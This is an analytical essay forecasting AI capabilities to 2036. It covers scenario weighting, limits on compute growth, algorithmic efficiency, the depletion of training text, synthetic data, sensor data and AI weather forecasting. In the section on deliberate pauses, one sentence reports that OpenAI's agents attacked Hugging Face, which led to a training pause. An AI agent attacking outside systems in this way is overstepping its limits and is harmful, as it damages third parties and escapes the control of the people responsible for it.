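| Progress | Weight at the start | Chance of no AGI by 2036 | Weight if there is no AGI by 2036 |
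| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| Steady | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Slow | 33% | 90% | 60% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For slow progress, a third of 90% is 30%, and dividing that by the overall chance of no AGI, which is 50% in this example, gives 60%. Slow progress started out no more likely than either alternative, but assuming that AGI hasn't arrived makes it more likely than the other two combined.

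This also changes what we should expect AI to be able to do. Suppose that the chance of AI handling month-long office projects by 2036 is 95% if progress is fast, 70% if it is steady and 20% if it is slow. The overall chance is then 62% with the starting weights and 42% with the new ones. Even 42% is probably too high, because fast progress that fails to produce AGI in ten years is unusual, and whatever prevented AGI might also have limited AI's ability to handle office projects.

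Most published forecasts for 2030 or 2035 include futures in which AGI arrives early, so they are probably somewhat too optimistic for a decade without it. 80,000 Hours gives its fast and medium scenarios a combined probability of 70%, and assuming no AGI by 2036 rules out most of them.

### What could keep AGI away

How far to lower expectations depends on why AGI hasn't arrived. If the only reason is a strict definition, they need little lowering. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list several advances that would not count as transformative AGI on their own, including self-driving vehicles that automate all driving jobs, robots that let warehouses and shops run with almost no people, and language models that read and write as well as humans.

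A technical limit would leave AI much more uneven. In the strongest case against rapid progress, according to 80,000 Hours, AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks, including much of mathematics and programming, but stays poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context. Reinforcement learning helps little with such work because the results can't be verified, and the training data contains few examples of it. AI would then be an extremely capable assistant, but the speed of the work would still depend on people. For example, if programmers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before.

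The main evidence against such a limit is that AI is getting better at messier work. 80,000 Hours reports that METR found models improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks in its set, although they started from a lower level. A limit could still appear later.

People could also hold AI back deliberately. The pauses in 2026 were much too short to prevent AGI for a decade. OpenAI says it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It announced a broader pause in September but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A ten-year delay would probably require an international agreement.

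The most detailed proposal for one is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

Plan A would limit AI abilities but still lead to AGI before 2036. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the plan, governments can inspect each other's data centres, and they set a shared limit on AI abilities that they raise together. They push for faster progress in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the top human geniuses. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the pause at around 2035, when AI matches top experts at almost all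 tasks.

That is AGI by almost any definition. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Plan A would delay superintelligence, but if it went as written, AGI would exist by 2036. Plan A gives a 5–20% chance that it or something like it happens, and none of that probability should count towards a decade without AGI.

A complete halt to progress, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would fit the assumption better. But the project thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race, according to *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary of the plan. A more hopeful commenter on the project's announcement thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years. Past agreements give some support to both views. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties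 on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

How capable AI would be during a halt depends on when the halt starts. If it began in 2027, the world would have roughly today's models and nearly ten years to find uses for them. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that even if AI were frozen at its present level, it would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. A halt in 2032 could leave AI only slightly short of AGI, although stopping at that point would take good timing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top experts if nobody intervenes.

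The remaining possibility is that AI companies run short of what they need to keep improving their models. 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow between 2028 and 2032. If both slowed dramatically, progress that now takes two years might take five to seven. If today's pace continued until the end of 2030 and then fell to a third, AI would have made about six years' worth of progress at today's pace by late 2036, instead of ten.

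Six years' worth is still a lot, since only seven years separate GPT-2 from the current frontier models. A shortage like this would therefore probably not prevent AGI unless some necessary ability was also hard to develop. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the leading AI chips, or a severe economic crisis could cause a worse shortage and set back large training runs by several years.

A technical limit could also cause a shortage. If AI can't do ill-defined work, companies will eventually have automated all the digital tasks whose results are easy to check, and revenue will stop growing. 80,000 Hours expects that free models would then catch up with the best commercial ones and reduce profits further, making the next round of research much harder to fund. A technical limit combined with a shortage is probably the most likely way to reach 2036 without AGI, because a limit alone would have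 to persist through ten years of rapidly growing investment, and a shortage alone would still allow a great deal of progress.

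## How far can computing power grow, and what would it buy?

Since 2010, AI developers have increased the compute used to train their largest models four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. Ten more years at that rate would multiply training compute by at least a million. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, but it would slow from a very high level, and methods and prices could keep improving afterwards.

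### From money to better models

Companies buy chips, run them for a few months to train a model, and usually get a better model if they use more compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that each year spending rises to about 2.5 times its previous level, chips become about 1.3 times as powerful, and adapting them better to AI work adds another factor of 1.3. Together these multiply training compute by about 4.2 a year, with most of the growth coming from spending.

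The last step, from compute to performance, relies on what researchers call scaling laws. A model's loss is its average error in predicting text. Each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by roughly the same amount, until it approaches a floor that no model can get below. These laws describe patterns in past results and may not hold for training runs larger than anyone has tried.

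They also concern only the loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. Compute is less closely linked to the abilities that customers care about. Epoch AI reports that training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. For each tenfold increase in compute, scores had recently risen by about 14% on GPQA and about 19% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

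Such trends help with forecasting only once models have started to improve at a task. While models still score no better than chance, it is hard to tell how much more compute they need. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that scaling had not yet much improved performance on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. A year later, AI was solving open research problems, though progress could as easily have been slower than expected.

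The most convincing version of the claim that scaling has "hit a wall" is that scaling still works, but companies find each further step harder to pay for, build and power. Epoch AI found little public evidence for a second version, that the scaling laws have failed. A third version is that a lower loss no longer brings the hoped-for gains on real tasks, but the first models known to be larger than GPT-4 scored about as well as their compute predicted.

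### What is growing, and how fast

Recent growth rates come mainly from two Epoch AI collections of data and research, *AI scaling* and *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds a figure for capital spending, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers earlier years. The table converts doubling times into yearly growth factors.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
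| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used to train frontier models | 4 to 5 times | 2010 to 2025 |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 2019 to 2025 |
| Compute in the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | Since mid-2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 2023 to 2026 |
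| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | About 1.5 times | March 2023 to mid-2026 |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending roughly triples each year.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because training runs got longer. Runs can't keep getting longer for long, because a competitor that starts later, with better chips and methods, will probably overtake a company that starts a year-long run. In a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, a colleague at Epoch AI, Edelman thought that once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow to between 2.5 and three times a year, and that this slowdown had probably already begun.

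Better methods also get more performance from each chip. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow about twelvefold a year.

The threefold figure is the least certain number here, because researchers can't count algorithmic efficiency the way they count chips. They have to find an older and a newer model that perform about equally well, then work out how much of the saving came from better methods. Comparing GPT-4 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how imprecise this is. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million, and DeepSeek reported spending $6 million on DeepSeek-V3's about two years later, a saving of 2.6 times a year. The true efficiency gain may be larger,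 because DeepSeek-V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, or smaller, because some of the saving had other causes.

Measurements of running models, rather than training them, give another figure. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the raw compute of its chips grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. An estimate of anywhere from twofold to fourfold growth a year seems defensible for algorithmic efficiency. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply efficiency by about 1,000 and the higher rate by about a million.

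### The 2030 projection, a year later

Epoch AI calculated that if training compute kept growing at its historical rate, the largest models of 2030 would need about 10^29 FLOP, about 1,000 times the compute behind the largest models of 2025. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that many calculations.

The cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which summarizes the same study, puts the cost at "over $100B". A single model would cost much less, probably billions of dollars, because a company can use the same cluster for many models. The run would draw about 10 gigawatts, more than almost any power station produces. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* lists the highest power draw of any single machine as 13 megawatts in January 2019 and 280 megawatts in 2025.

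Epoch AI found no obstacle that would clearly prevent this. Developers could add power quickly with solar panels and batteries or with gas generators that bypass the grid, and they could spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI (2025) also found that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. Public text might run out before 2030, but models can generate training material themselves. Developers could fund the expansion if revenue kept growing as it had. The projection is most secure up to 2028, because companies had already committed to the clusters for that period. Google DeepMind's parent company has an obvious interest in the conclusion, although Epoch AI states in the study that the views are its own.

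Running models for customers might also take so much compute that little remains for training. Epoch AI doubted this, because more training can reduce the compute needed to run a model. Suppose a company uses one unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. If ten times as much training compute produces a model that does the same work with a tenth of the running compute, the company needs ten units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. As long as such trades are available, companies have little reason to leave training short of compute.

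Newer evidence fits the projection less well. In June 2026, Epoch AI measured the largest single data centres in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The largest had 100,000 in September 2024, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI expected no much larger site until the second half of 2027, followed by two with more than three million each around the start of 2028.

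The record has grown about 3.3-fold a year, though random errors in the data mean the true rate could be from 2.3 to 5.1. At 3.3-fold a year, it would grow about 390-fold in five years, well short of 1,000-fold. Companies could make up the difference by linking sites, but Epoch AI notes that training clusters made of several campuses are still uncommon.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran one large open model. The researchers modelled the limits set by calculation and by moving data out of memory, then corrected their model against 111 real test runs. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second with short requests, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, a length that long coding sessions easily reach. One agent working through a large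 program can therefore use far more capacity than a person chatting.

The researchers estimated that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. They call their estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in demand are. In November, Epoch AI reported 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, which is faster than the researchers' estimate but still below their estimated growth in demand. A shortage would raise the price of the best models, and Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at busy times.

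### Why growth should slow around 2030

Much of the recent growth came from AI getting a larger share of a total that grows more slowly. A share can't go above 100%, so this kind of growth has to end.

Chip production is the most important case. TSMC's most advanced production lines made mostly phone chips until recently, but 80,000 Hours reports that AI chips already take about half of that capacity. Doubling AI chip production again would use up the rest, and supply could then grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only one company, ASML, makes them.

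According to 80,000 Hours, chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029, even with ASML working at full capacity. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, available computing power would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3), compared with three to five recently. Progress that used to take two years would probably take three to five.

Individual training runs have a similar limit. According to Epoch AI, a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips, and that capacity grew 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year without longer runs, a run's share would roughly double every year, and within about six years one run would need every leading AI chip in the world. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so taking chips from other users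 could increase their combined supply three- to fivefold at most.

Electricity and money also get harder to find as computing power grows. 80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level. Another tenfold increase would raise that to 40%. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, and a further hundredfold increase would cost trillions.

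The main reply is that AI may earn those trillions. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI at about $100 billion a year. Revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and even faster in the first nine months of 2026. Another four years of tripling would bring it close to $10 trillion. Revenue on that scale could pay for many more chip factories, since TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years. AI companies could also afford to pay two or three times as much for electricity, which is a small part of their costs.

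This reply is much weaker if AGI is not reached. 80,000 Hours itself thinks that systems earning $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI, in the sense of doing most remote work. Less capable systems would probably earn much less.

Another reply is that researchers keep finding new ways to use compute. When gains from pretraining seemed to slow in 2024, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became the main source of progress. 80,000 Hours expects at least one more such change by 2030. But part of the gain from reinforcement learning can't be repeated. It used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses more than half, so its compute can now grow only about as fast as the total.

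Chips should also keep improving. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that finds AI hardware could improve at least 50-fold, enough for about 15 years of growth at 1.3 times a year. Growth could still slow, but this evidence makes a complete stop unlikely unless governments impose one or a war causes one. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, but also that it will continue or become much faster.

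### Three paths to 2036

A simple calculation shows what a slowdown would do to effective compute. It starts in late 2026 and assumes that training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year until late 2030. After that, there are three paths:

- Growth continues at twelvefold a year.
- Growth halves when counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Twelvefold growth is 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, and half of that is 0.54, or about 3.5-fold growth.
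- Training budgets stay flat. Chips still give 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year and methods still improve threefold, so effective compute grows 3.9 times.

| Path after 2030 | Growth per year after 2030 | Effective compute in late 2036, as a multiple of late 2026 | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current growth | 12 times | 62 billion | 10.8 |
| Half the yearly orders of magnitude | 3.5 times | 36 million | 7.6 |
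| Flat budget | 3.9 times | 73 million | 7.9 |

The first path is close to impossible. Epoch AI found that the power used by the largest training run had been growing by a factor of 2.1 a year. If that growth continued from 10 gigawatts in 2030, the largest run would use about 860 gigawatts in 2036, or 70% of all the generating capacity in the United States today. If the price of the cluster kept growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, it would reach about $9 trillion.

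Freezing the budget does slightly better than halving the growth because the calculation assumes that methods improve threefold a year whatever happens to compute. This is its weakest assumption. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute, and 80,000 Hours expects slower growth in compute to slow this work too. If methods improved only half as fast after 2030, again measured in orders of magnitude, a flat budget would give a factor of 2.7 million, or 6.4 orders of magnitude.

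The growth assumed for the years before 2030 may also be too high. If training compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of four, it would reach only a sixth or a seventh of the projected level in 2030.

Even 6.4 orders of magnitude is more than the growth in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which 80,000 Hours estimates at about 300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. That much growth doesn't guarantee that AI in 2036 will be at least as far ahead of today's models as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2.

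Equal steps in compute don't produce equal steps in ability. A model that scores 70% on a test and gains 14 points with each tenfold increase in compute reaches the maximum score after about two such increases. Whether further compute improves its other abilities depends on what the company trains it to do. On long tasks, several tenfold increases might bring no visible improvement before a sudden one.

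Effective compute also depends on which abilities researchers measure. If someone discovers a way to train models in mathematics with a tenth of the compute, effective compute for mathematics grows by an order of magnitude, but it may not grow at all for running a two-year building project. If most new methods in the early 2030s help with tasks that a program can check, effective compute could grow by six or seven orders of magnitude for those tasks and by much less for others.

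### Old abilities get cheap

The price of a given ability can keep falling even if the best models stop improving. GPT-4o, for example, cost a quarter to a sixth as much to use as GPT-4 did at launch, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, a model anyone can download, scores close to what GPT-5 did in August 2025. In May 2026 it cost $4 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5, a stronger model OpenAI had released that April, cost about $30.

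A chip shortage would make the newest and largest models expensive, but it need not stop this, because Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's best models quickly. Competition also pushes prices down, since the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI.

Users can already get some future abilities early by paying for more computation. 80,000 Hours suggests that spending 100,000 times as much on a question might get an answer two years early. OpenAI says its models produced more than 100 billion tokens in reaching their claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. At GPT-5.5's price, that many tokens would cost about $3 million.

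If the cost of such work fell fourfold a year, the rate that Genewein and his colleagues estimated, the same work would cost about $3 in 2036. If the cost only halved each year, it would be about $3,000, which a university department could easily afford.

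## How much data will there be, and what would more sensors add?

More computing power helps only if developers have data worth training on. Language models have mostly been trained on text that people wrote and published online, and the supply of that text is limited.

### When the text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 and 1,000 trillion. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. The estimate excludes text too poor for training and accounts for models training on the same text several times. The paper gives an 80% chance that developers will start training on the entire stock between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, still cites those dates.

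In 2022 the same team counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that it would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The usable stock grew because developers learned to use more of what people had already written, and that could happen again.

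Crawling the web more thoroughly would add little text. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web supply much of the text in training sets, visits only some of the pages it knows about. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) estimates that one crawl misses 58 million high-quality pages, or roughly 58 billion tokens, which is about 0.02% of the stock of 300 trillion tokens. Even if each of the 100 or so crawls to date had missed a different set of pages, the total would be about 2% of the stock. The estimate depends on the unvisited pages on a site being as good as the visited ones.

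When the text runs out depends on how developers divide computing power between larger models and more text. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, and a fixed amount of compute gives the best results at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on D tokens should therefore have D/20 parameters, and training it takes 6 × D/20 × D, or 0.3 × D², FLOP. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times as much compute needs only ten times as much text. A run of 10^29 FLOP, the size that Epoch AI projected for 2030, would need about 580 trillion tokens. That is nearly twice the central estimate of the stock of text but well within its range of uncertainty.

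Developers often use more text than this, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3-70B used about ten times the usual ratio of text to model size. They calculate that developers would use up the stock by 2027 at five times the usual ratio, and by 2025 at a hundred times.

Epoch AI reports that training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. If the largest training set had 30 trillion tokens in late 2026 and growth continued at that rate, the largest would reach 100 trillion in early 2028, 300 trillion in early 2029 and 1,000 trillion in mid-2030. A tenfold error in the size of the stock would therefore move the date when training sets match it by only a little over two years.

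Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equal to those from up to 100 times as much compute before performance levelled off. They also calculate that, at the usual ratio of text to model size, the existing text is enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If training budgets stayed flat after 2030 and compute grew only because chips improved by 1.3 times a year, the largest run in 2036 would use about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, ten times what the text supports. The extra compute would still improve models, but by less than it does today, and the larger models would cost more to run.

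The web keeps growing, but AI now writes much of what is new. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Pew Research Center cites a lower figure, 35%, from a 2026 study of Internet Archive data. At either share, developers can no longer assume that a person wrote a new page. Some companies now pay for text instead, as Amazon did when it licensed the New York Times' articles in May 2025.

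Private messages would be a much larger source, but Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use them at scale. The legal obstacles are serious, and the messages are split among competing platforms.

### Data that models make themselves

Synthetic data, which is training data produced by models or simulators, has eased the shortage most for tasks with checkable answers, because a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning serve as its training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human data with checkable answers. The training process generated trillions of tokens from these, or roughly 100,000 for each human token.

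AI companies could easily generate more text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day, mostly for customers. At that rate, they would match the entire stock of human-written text in about eight years, and they presumably produce far more today.

The quality of the checking matters more than the amount of text. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers right, and the answers that pass a check become new training data. If the check never makes mistakes, all of that data is correct. Suppose instead that another model judges the answers, accepting 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would accept 90 right ones and 180 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the training data would be wrong. Although this judge is correct 81% of the time, it would be a poor source of training data for a task the model usually fails.

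Another worry is that a model can only generate data that reflects what it has already learned. Epoch AI mentions early evidence of this limit in reinforcement learning, but adds that developers can use more than a model's own output to produce synthetic data. AI's more recent solutions to open mathematical problems show that generating answers and checking them can produce results that no person had written down, at least where the checks are reliable.

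In pretraining, where a model gets its general knowledge, synthetic data has helped much less. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can make up for a shortage of real text. Earlier research showed that performance can collapse if developers replace real data with synthetic data. Later work found that keeping some real data prevents this, but adding more synthetic data doesn't necessarily improve the model. Mixing real and synthetic data can make training five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data alone.

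Such a collapse can begin by chance. Suppose an unusual expression appears in one of every 10,000 texts, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 10,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. If none does, a second model trained only on those texts would have no examples to learn from. Over several generations of models, rare words, opinions and facts disappear, leaving only common ones. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) also lists a lack of linguistic diversity among the main problems with synthetic text.

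Developers can also rewrite real text instead of inventing new text. They normally discard much of what they collect from the web because it is badly written or cluttered. *RePro* (2025) describes a model trained to rewrite such pages, with rewards for both quality and faithfulness to the original. Rewriting recovers information that would otherwise be discarded, but it can't add anything that the original page didn't contain.

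Synthetic data helps mainly where its correctness can be checked, and this is the limit that matters most for AI in the 2030s. A model can write a million programs and find out within hours which ones work. But if it writes a million plausible accounts of how patients responded to a new drug, nobody learns anything about the drug. Synthetic data will therefore probably widen the gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on everything else.

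Carefully selecting training data can partly make up for having less of it. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers concentrated on removing duplicates and choosing good text. Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, yet according to the report the two models achieve comparable results on several benchmarks. "Comparable" overstates Olmo's performance on at least one of them. On a 2025 mathematics exam, the report lists a score of 78.1% for Olmo 3, which is good for a model of its size, and 92.7% for Grok 4.

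### Why the volume of data is a poor guide

People who expect data to remain plentiful often point to video and sensors, which produce far more data than writers do. A camera that records at 5 megabits a second produces about 20 terabytes a year. In a year, three such cameras produce about as much data as there is in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which takes up 60 terabytes at four bytes per token.

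Three cameras on a car park could not replace most of what people have published online, because most of their 60 terabytes of footage would show the same tarmac in slightly different light.

Counting tokens instead of bytes gives a very different result. Villalobos and colleagues treat one second of video as equal to about 30 tokens of text, so the three cameras produce only 2.8 billion tokens a year, about 5,000 times fewer than the text. Video still looks plentiful by this measure, because about 320,000 cameras would match the whole 300-trillion-token stock of text in a year. Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio could increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, though it says nobody knows how to compare them properly with text.

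The car park footage lacks variety, so a model that learns a lot from the first hour will learn very little from the thousandth unless something new happens. Text is much more varied, partly because people rarely write down what everyone can already see. It also describes the physical world well enough for a model to pick up some everyday physics without any video, as GPT-4 showed with its answer about the object on a moving table.

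The footage also lacks labels, which specify what a model should notice or predict. A model can learn some things without labels, such as how to predict the next frame. But to learn to distinguish a cancerous skin mark from a similar harmless one, it needs a diagnosis with each picture.

Most recordings also don't show what somebody did on purpose, what else they could have done and what happened as a result. Genewein and colleagues point out that watching others is sometimes not enough to learn to make decisions, however much data there is. For example, if nurses at a hospital give the most oxygen to the sickest patients, recordings from that hospital would show that patients on a lot of oxygen die more often. A model could use this to predict deaths quite accurately, but if it chose treatments on the same basis, it would withhold oxygen from the people who need it most. More recordings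 from the same hospital would make the model more confident without correcting the error. It would need data on how ill each patient was, or on what happened when nurses made different choices for similar patients.

A small dataset can be more useful than a huge one if it contains the right information. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on existing databases that paired protein sequences with experimentally determined structures. According to a US National Academies report quoted by Epoch AI, most other data in the life sciences is fragmented, and well-curated data suitable for training is scarce. So AlphaFold's success doesn't mean that similar systems for the rest of biology will follow quickly.

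### Cheap sensors, expensive data

Sensors will almost certainly become more common by 2036, but the device is often a small part of what its data costs. At an assumed $15 per terabyte of storage, keeping one year of footage from the camera above would cost $300, which is more than many cameras cost. A million such cameras would produce 20 million terabytes a year, and sending it all to a data centre as it was recorded would take 5 terabits per second of bandwidth. Even if the cameras were half the price, it would make more sense to process the video on the spot, keep a few clips and delete the rest.

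Even if storage were free, most sensors would record only part of what a model needs.

| Sensor | What it records | What a model would often need as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed camera | Appearance and movement in one place | Many different places, and the reasons for what people do |
| Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses | Shapes and distances | What the objects are and how they are likely to behave |
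| Satellite | Land, sea and cloud over large areas | Measurements on the ground to compare with the images |
| Wearable | Heart rate, movement and sleep | Diagnoses, treatments and how the patients fared |
| Touch sensor | Pressure and slipping | What the hand was meant to do, and whether it succeeded |

The missing information often belongs to somebody else. A watch manufacturer may have years of heart-rate data, but hospitals have the diagnoses, and patients may not want either to share their data. As with private messages, the law and competition between owners both make sharing harder. Companies can sometimes agree to share what they have. Stanford HAI reports that life sciences companies such as Bristol Myers Squibb are seeking proprietary data for AI, much as technology companies seek news articles.

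Touch data poses a different problem because no archive of it exists. People have uploaded photographs and videos for decades, but hardly anyone has recorded what it feels like to turn a key. Someone has to collect this data from scratch, and how quickly robots improve depends partly on how quickly that happens.

Even organisations that want to share their readings may not deliver them in time. Epoch AI describes field instruments whose readings researchers upload only every few weeks, which is soon enough for a study but too late for the next day's forecast. Networks of instruments also need funding, cooperation between institutions and sometimes permission to install the equipment, and cheaper sensors don't make any of these much easier to get.

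### Weather forecasting, where the data was ready

Weather forecasting shows what AI can do when instrument data is good. For decades, forecasters have divided the atmosphere into a grid and used supercomputers to calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. An AI model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. It applies these patterns to today's weather to make a forecast, then to its own forecasts to predict further ahead.

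According to Epoch AI, AI weather forecasts do at least as well as the best physics-based ones on most benchmarks, from a few hours to more than a week ahead. They can do 10–30% better on important quantities such as temperature, pressure, wind and rain or snow. The physics-based forecasts in this comparison are ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions that show how uncertain the outcome is.

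AI forecasts also take much less computing power. Training GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, took five days on 32 specialised chips. It can make a forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while leading physics-based methods take hours on a supercomputer. A small research group can therefore experiment with weather models in a way that was impossible before.

These are research results, but weather services have started to use such models in their daily work. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national services, has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since 2025. It has good reason to keep both, because the AI models still depend on physics-based modelling.

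That dependence starts with the training data. Weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites leave large gaps, especially over oceans and high in the atmosphere. To fill them, scientists run a physics-based model over past decades and keep correcting it with measurements. The result, called a reanalysis, is a best estimate of the weather at every point on a grid at regular intervals. Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, so their training data comes partly from a simulation. Epoch AI concludes that AI adds to physics-based models rather than fully replacing them.

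Researchers have also built experimental models that learn directly from observations. These could use measurements that a reanalysis ignores or distorts, but they must also infer what happens where there are no measurements. A weather researcher told Epoch AI that more effort to collect and use better data could lead to an "observation-driven approach" to forecasting. If that worked, new sensors would improve forecasts more directly than they do now.

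Even with better measurements, weather forecasts would be limited because small errors in the starting conditions grow. If errors doubled every two days, measurements that were twice as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only two days, and measurements that were ten times as accurate by less than a week. Scientists have traditionally thought that the weather at a particular place and time can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. Epoch AI cites early work suggesting that AI could forecast further ahead, but this remains uncertain.

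Another difficulty with rare events is that records contain few examples of them. If a certain kind of storm strikes a region once in 50 years, a 40-year record will probably contain one or none. More sensors would record the next storm in more detail, but they wouldn't increase the number of storms in the region's record. Data from other regions can help, and so can simulated storms if the simulation gets such storms right.

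Epoch AI expects that forecasts could be more accurate, more frequent and better calibrated by 2030. A forecast is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. It is less certain that people will use these forecasts well. The potential value is large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that better hurricane forecasts saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020. By 2036, if weather services keep their instruments running and research continues at a similar pace, very good local forecasts for the next few days should be cheap almost everywhere. A reliable forecast for a particular afternoon a month ahead is much less likely.

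Weather forecasting suits AI unusually well. The correct answer to each forecast arrives on its own, usually within days, so nobody has to label the data. Forecasts also don't change the weather, so a model can learn from passive records without having to work out the effects of its own actions. Few other uses of sensors have all these advantages, so it is risky to expect the same success in medicine or business just because those fields are also collecting more data.

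### Do some skills take years of practice in the world?

Some skills may require data that only systems in everyday use can supply. If so, AI could not acquire them quickly even with enormous computing power, because someone would first have to build and sell the systems, then wait for the data to accumulate. Driving is the usual example, but the same argument applies to running a factory or treating a chronic illness.

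Genewein and colleagues support part of this argument, although they are writing about AI far beyond human ability. They note that experiments in the physical world run in real time and can't be sped up unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. A computer a thousand times faster wouldn't shorten a five-year medical trial, for example. They list the weather, living organisms, economies and societies among the things that are hard to simulate.

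Others argue that simulation and better learning methods can replace most of this experience. Weather forecasting gives this view some support, since AI models have learned a great deal from reanalyses, which are partly simulations. Villalobos and colleagues expect companies to put much more money into using data efficiently as it becomes scarcer, and they expect these efforts to succeed. People also learn most jobs from far less experience than AI systems use, although it is an open question whether AI will match them.

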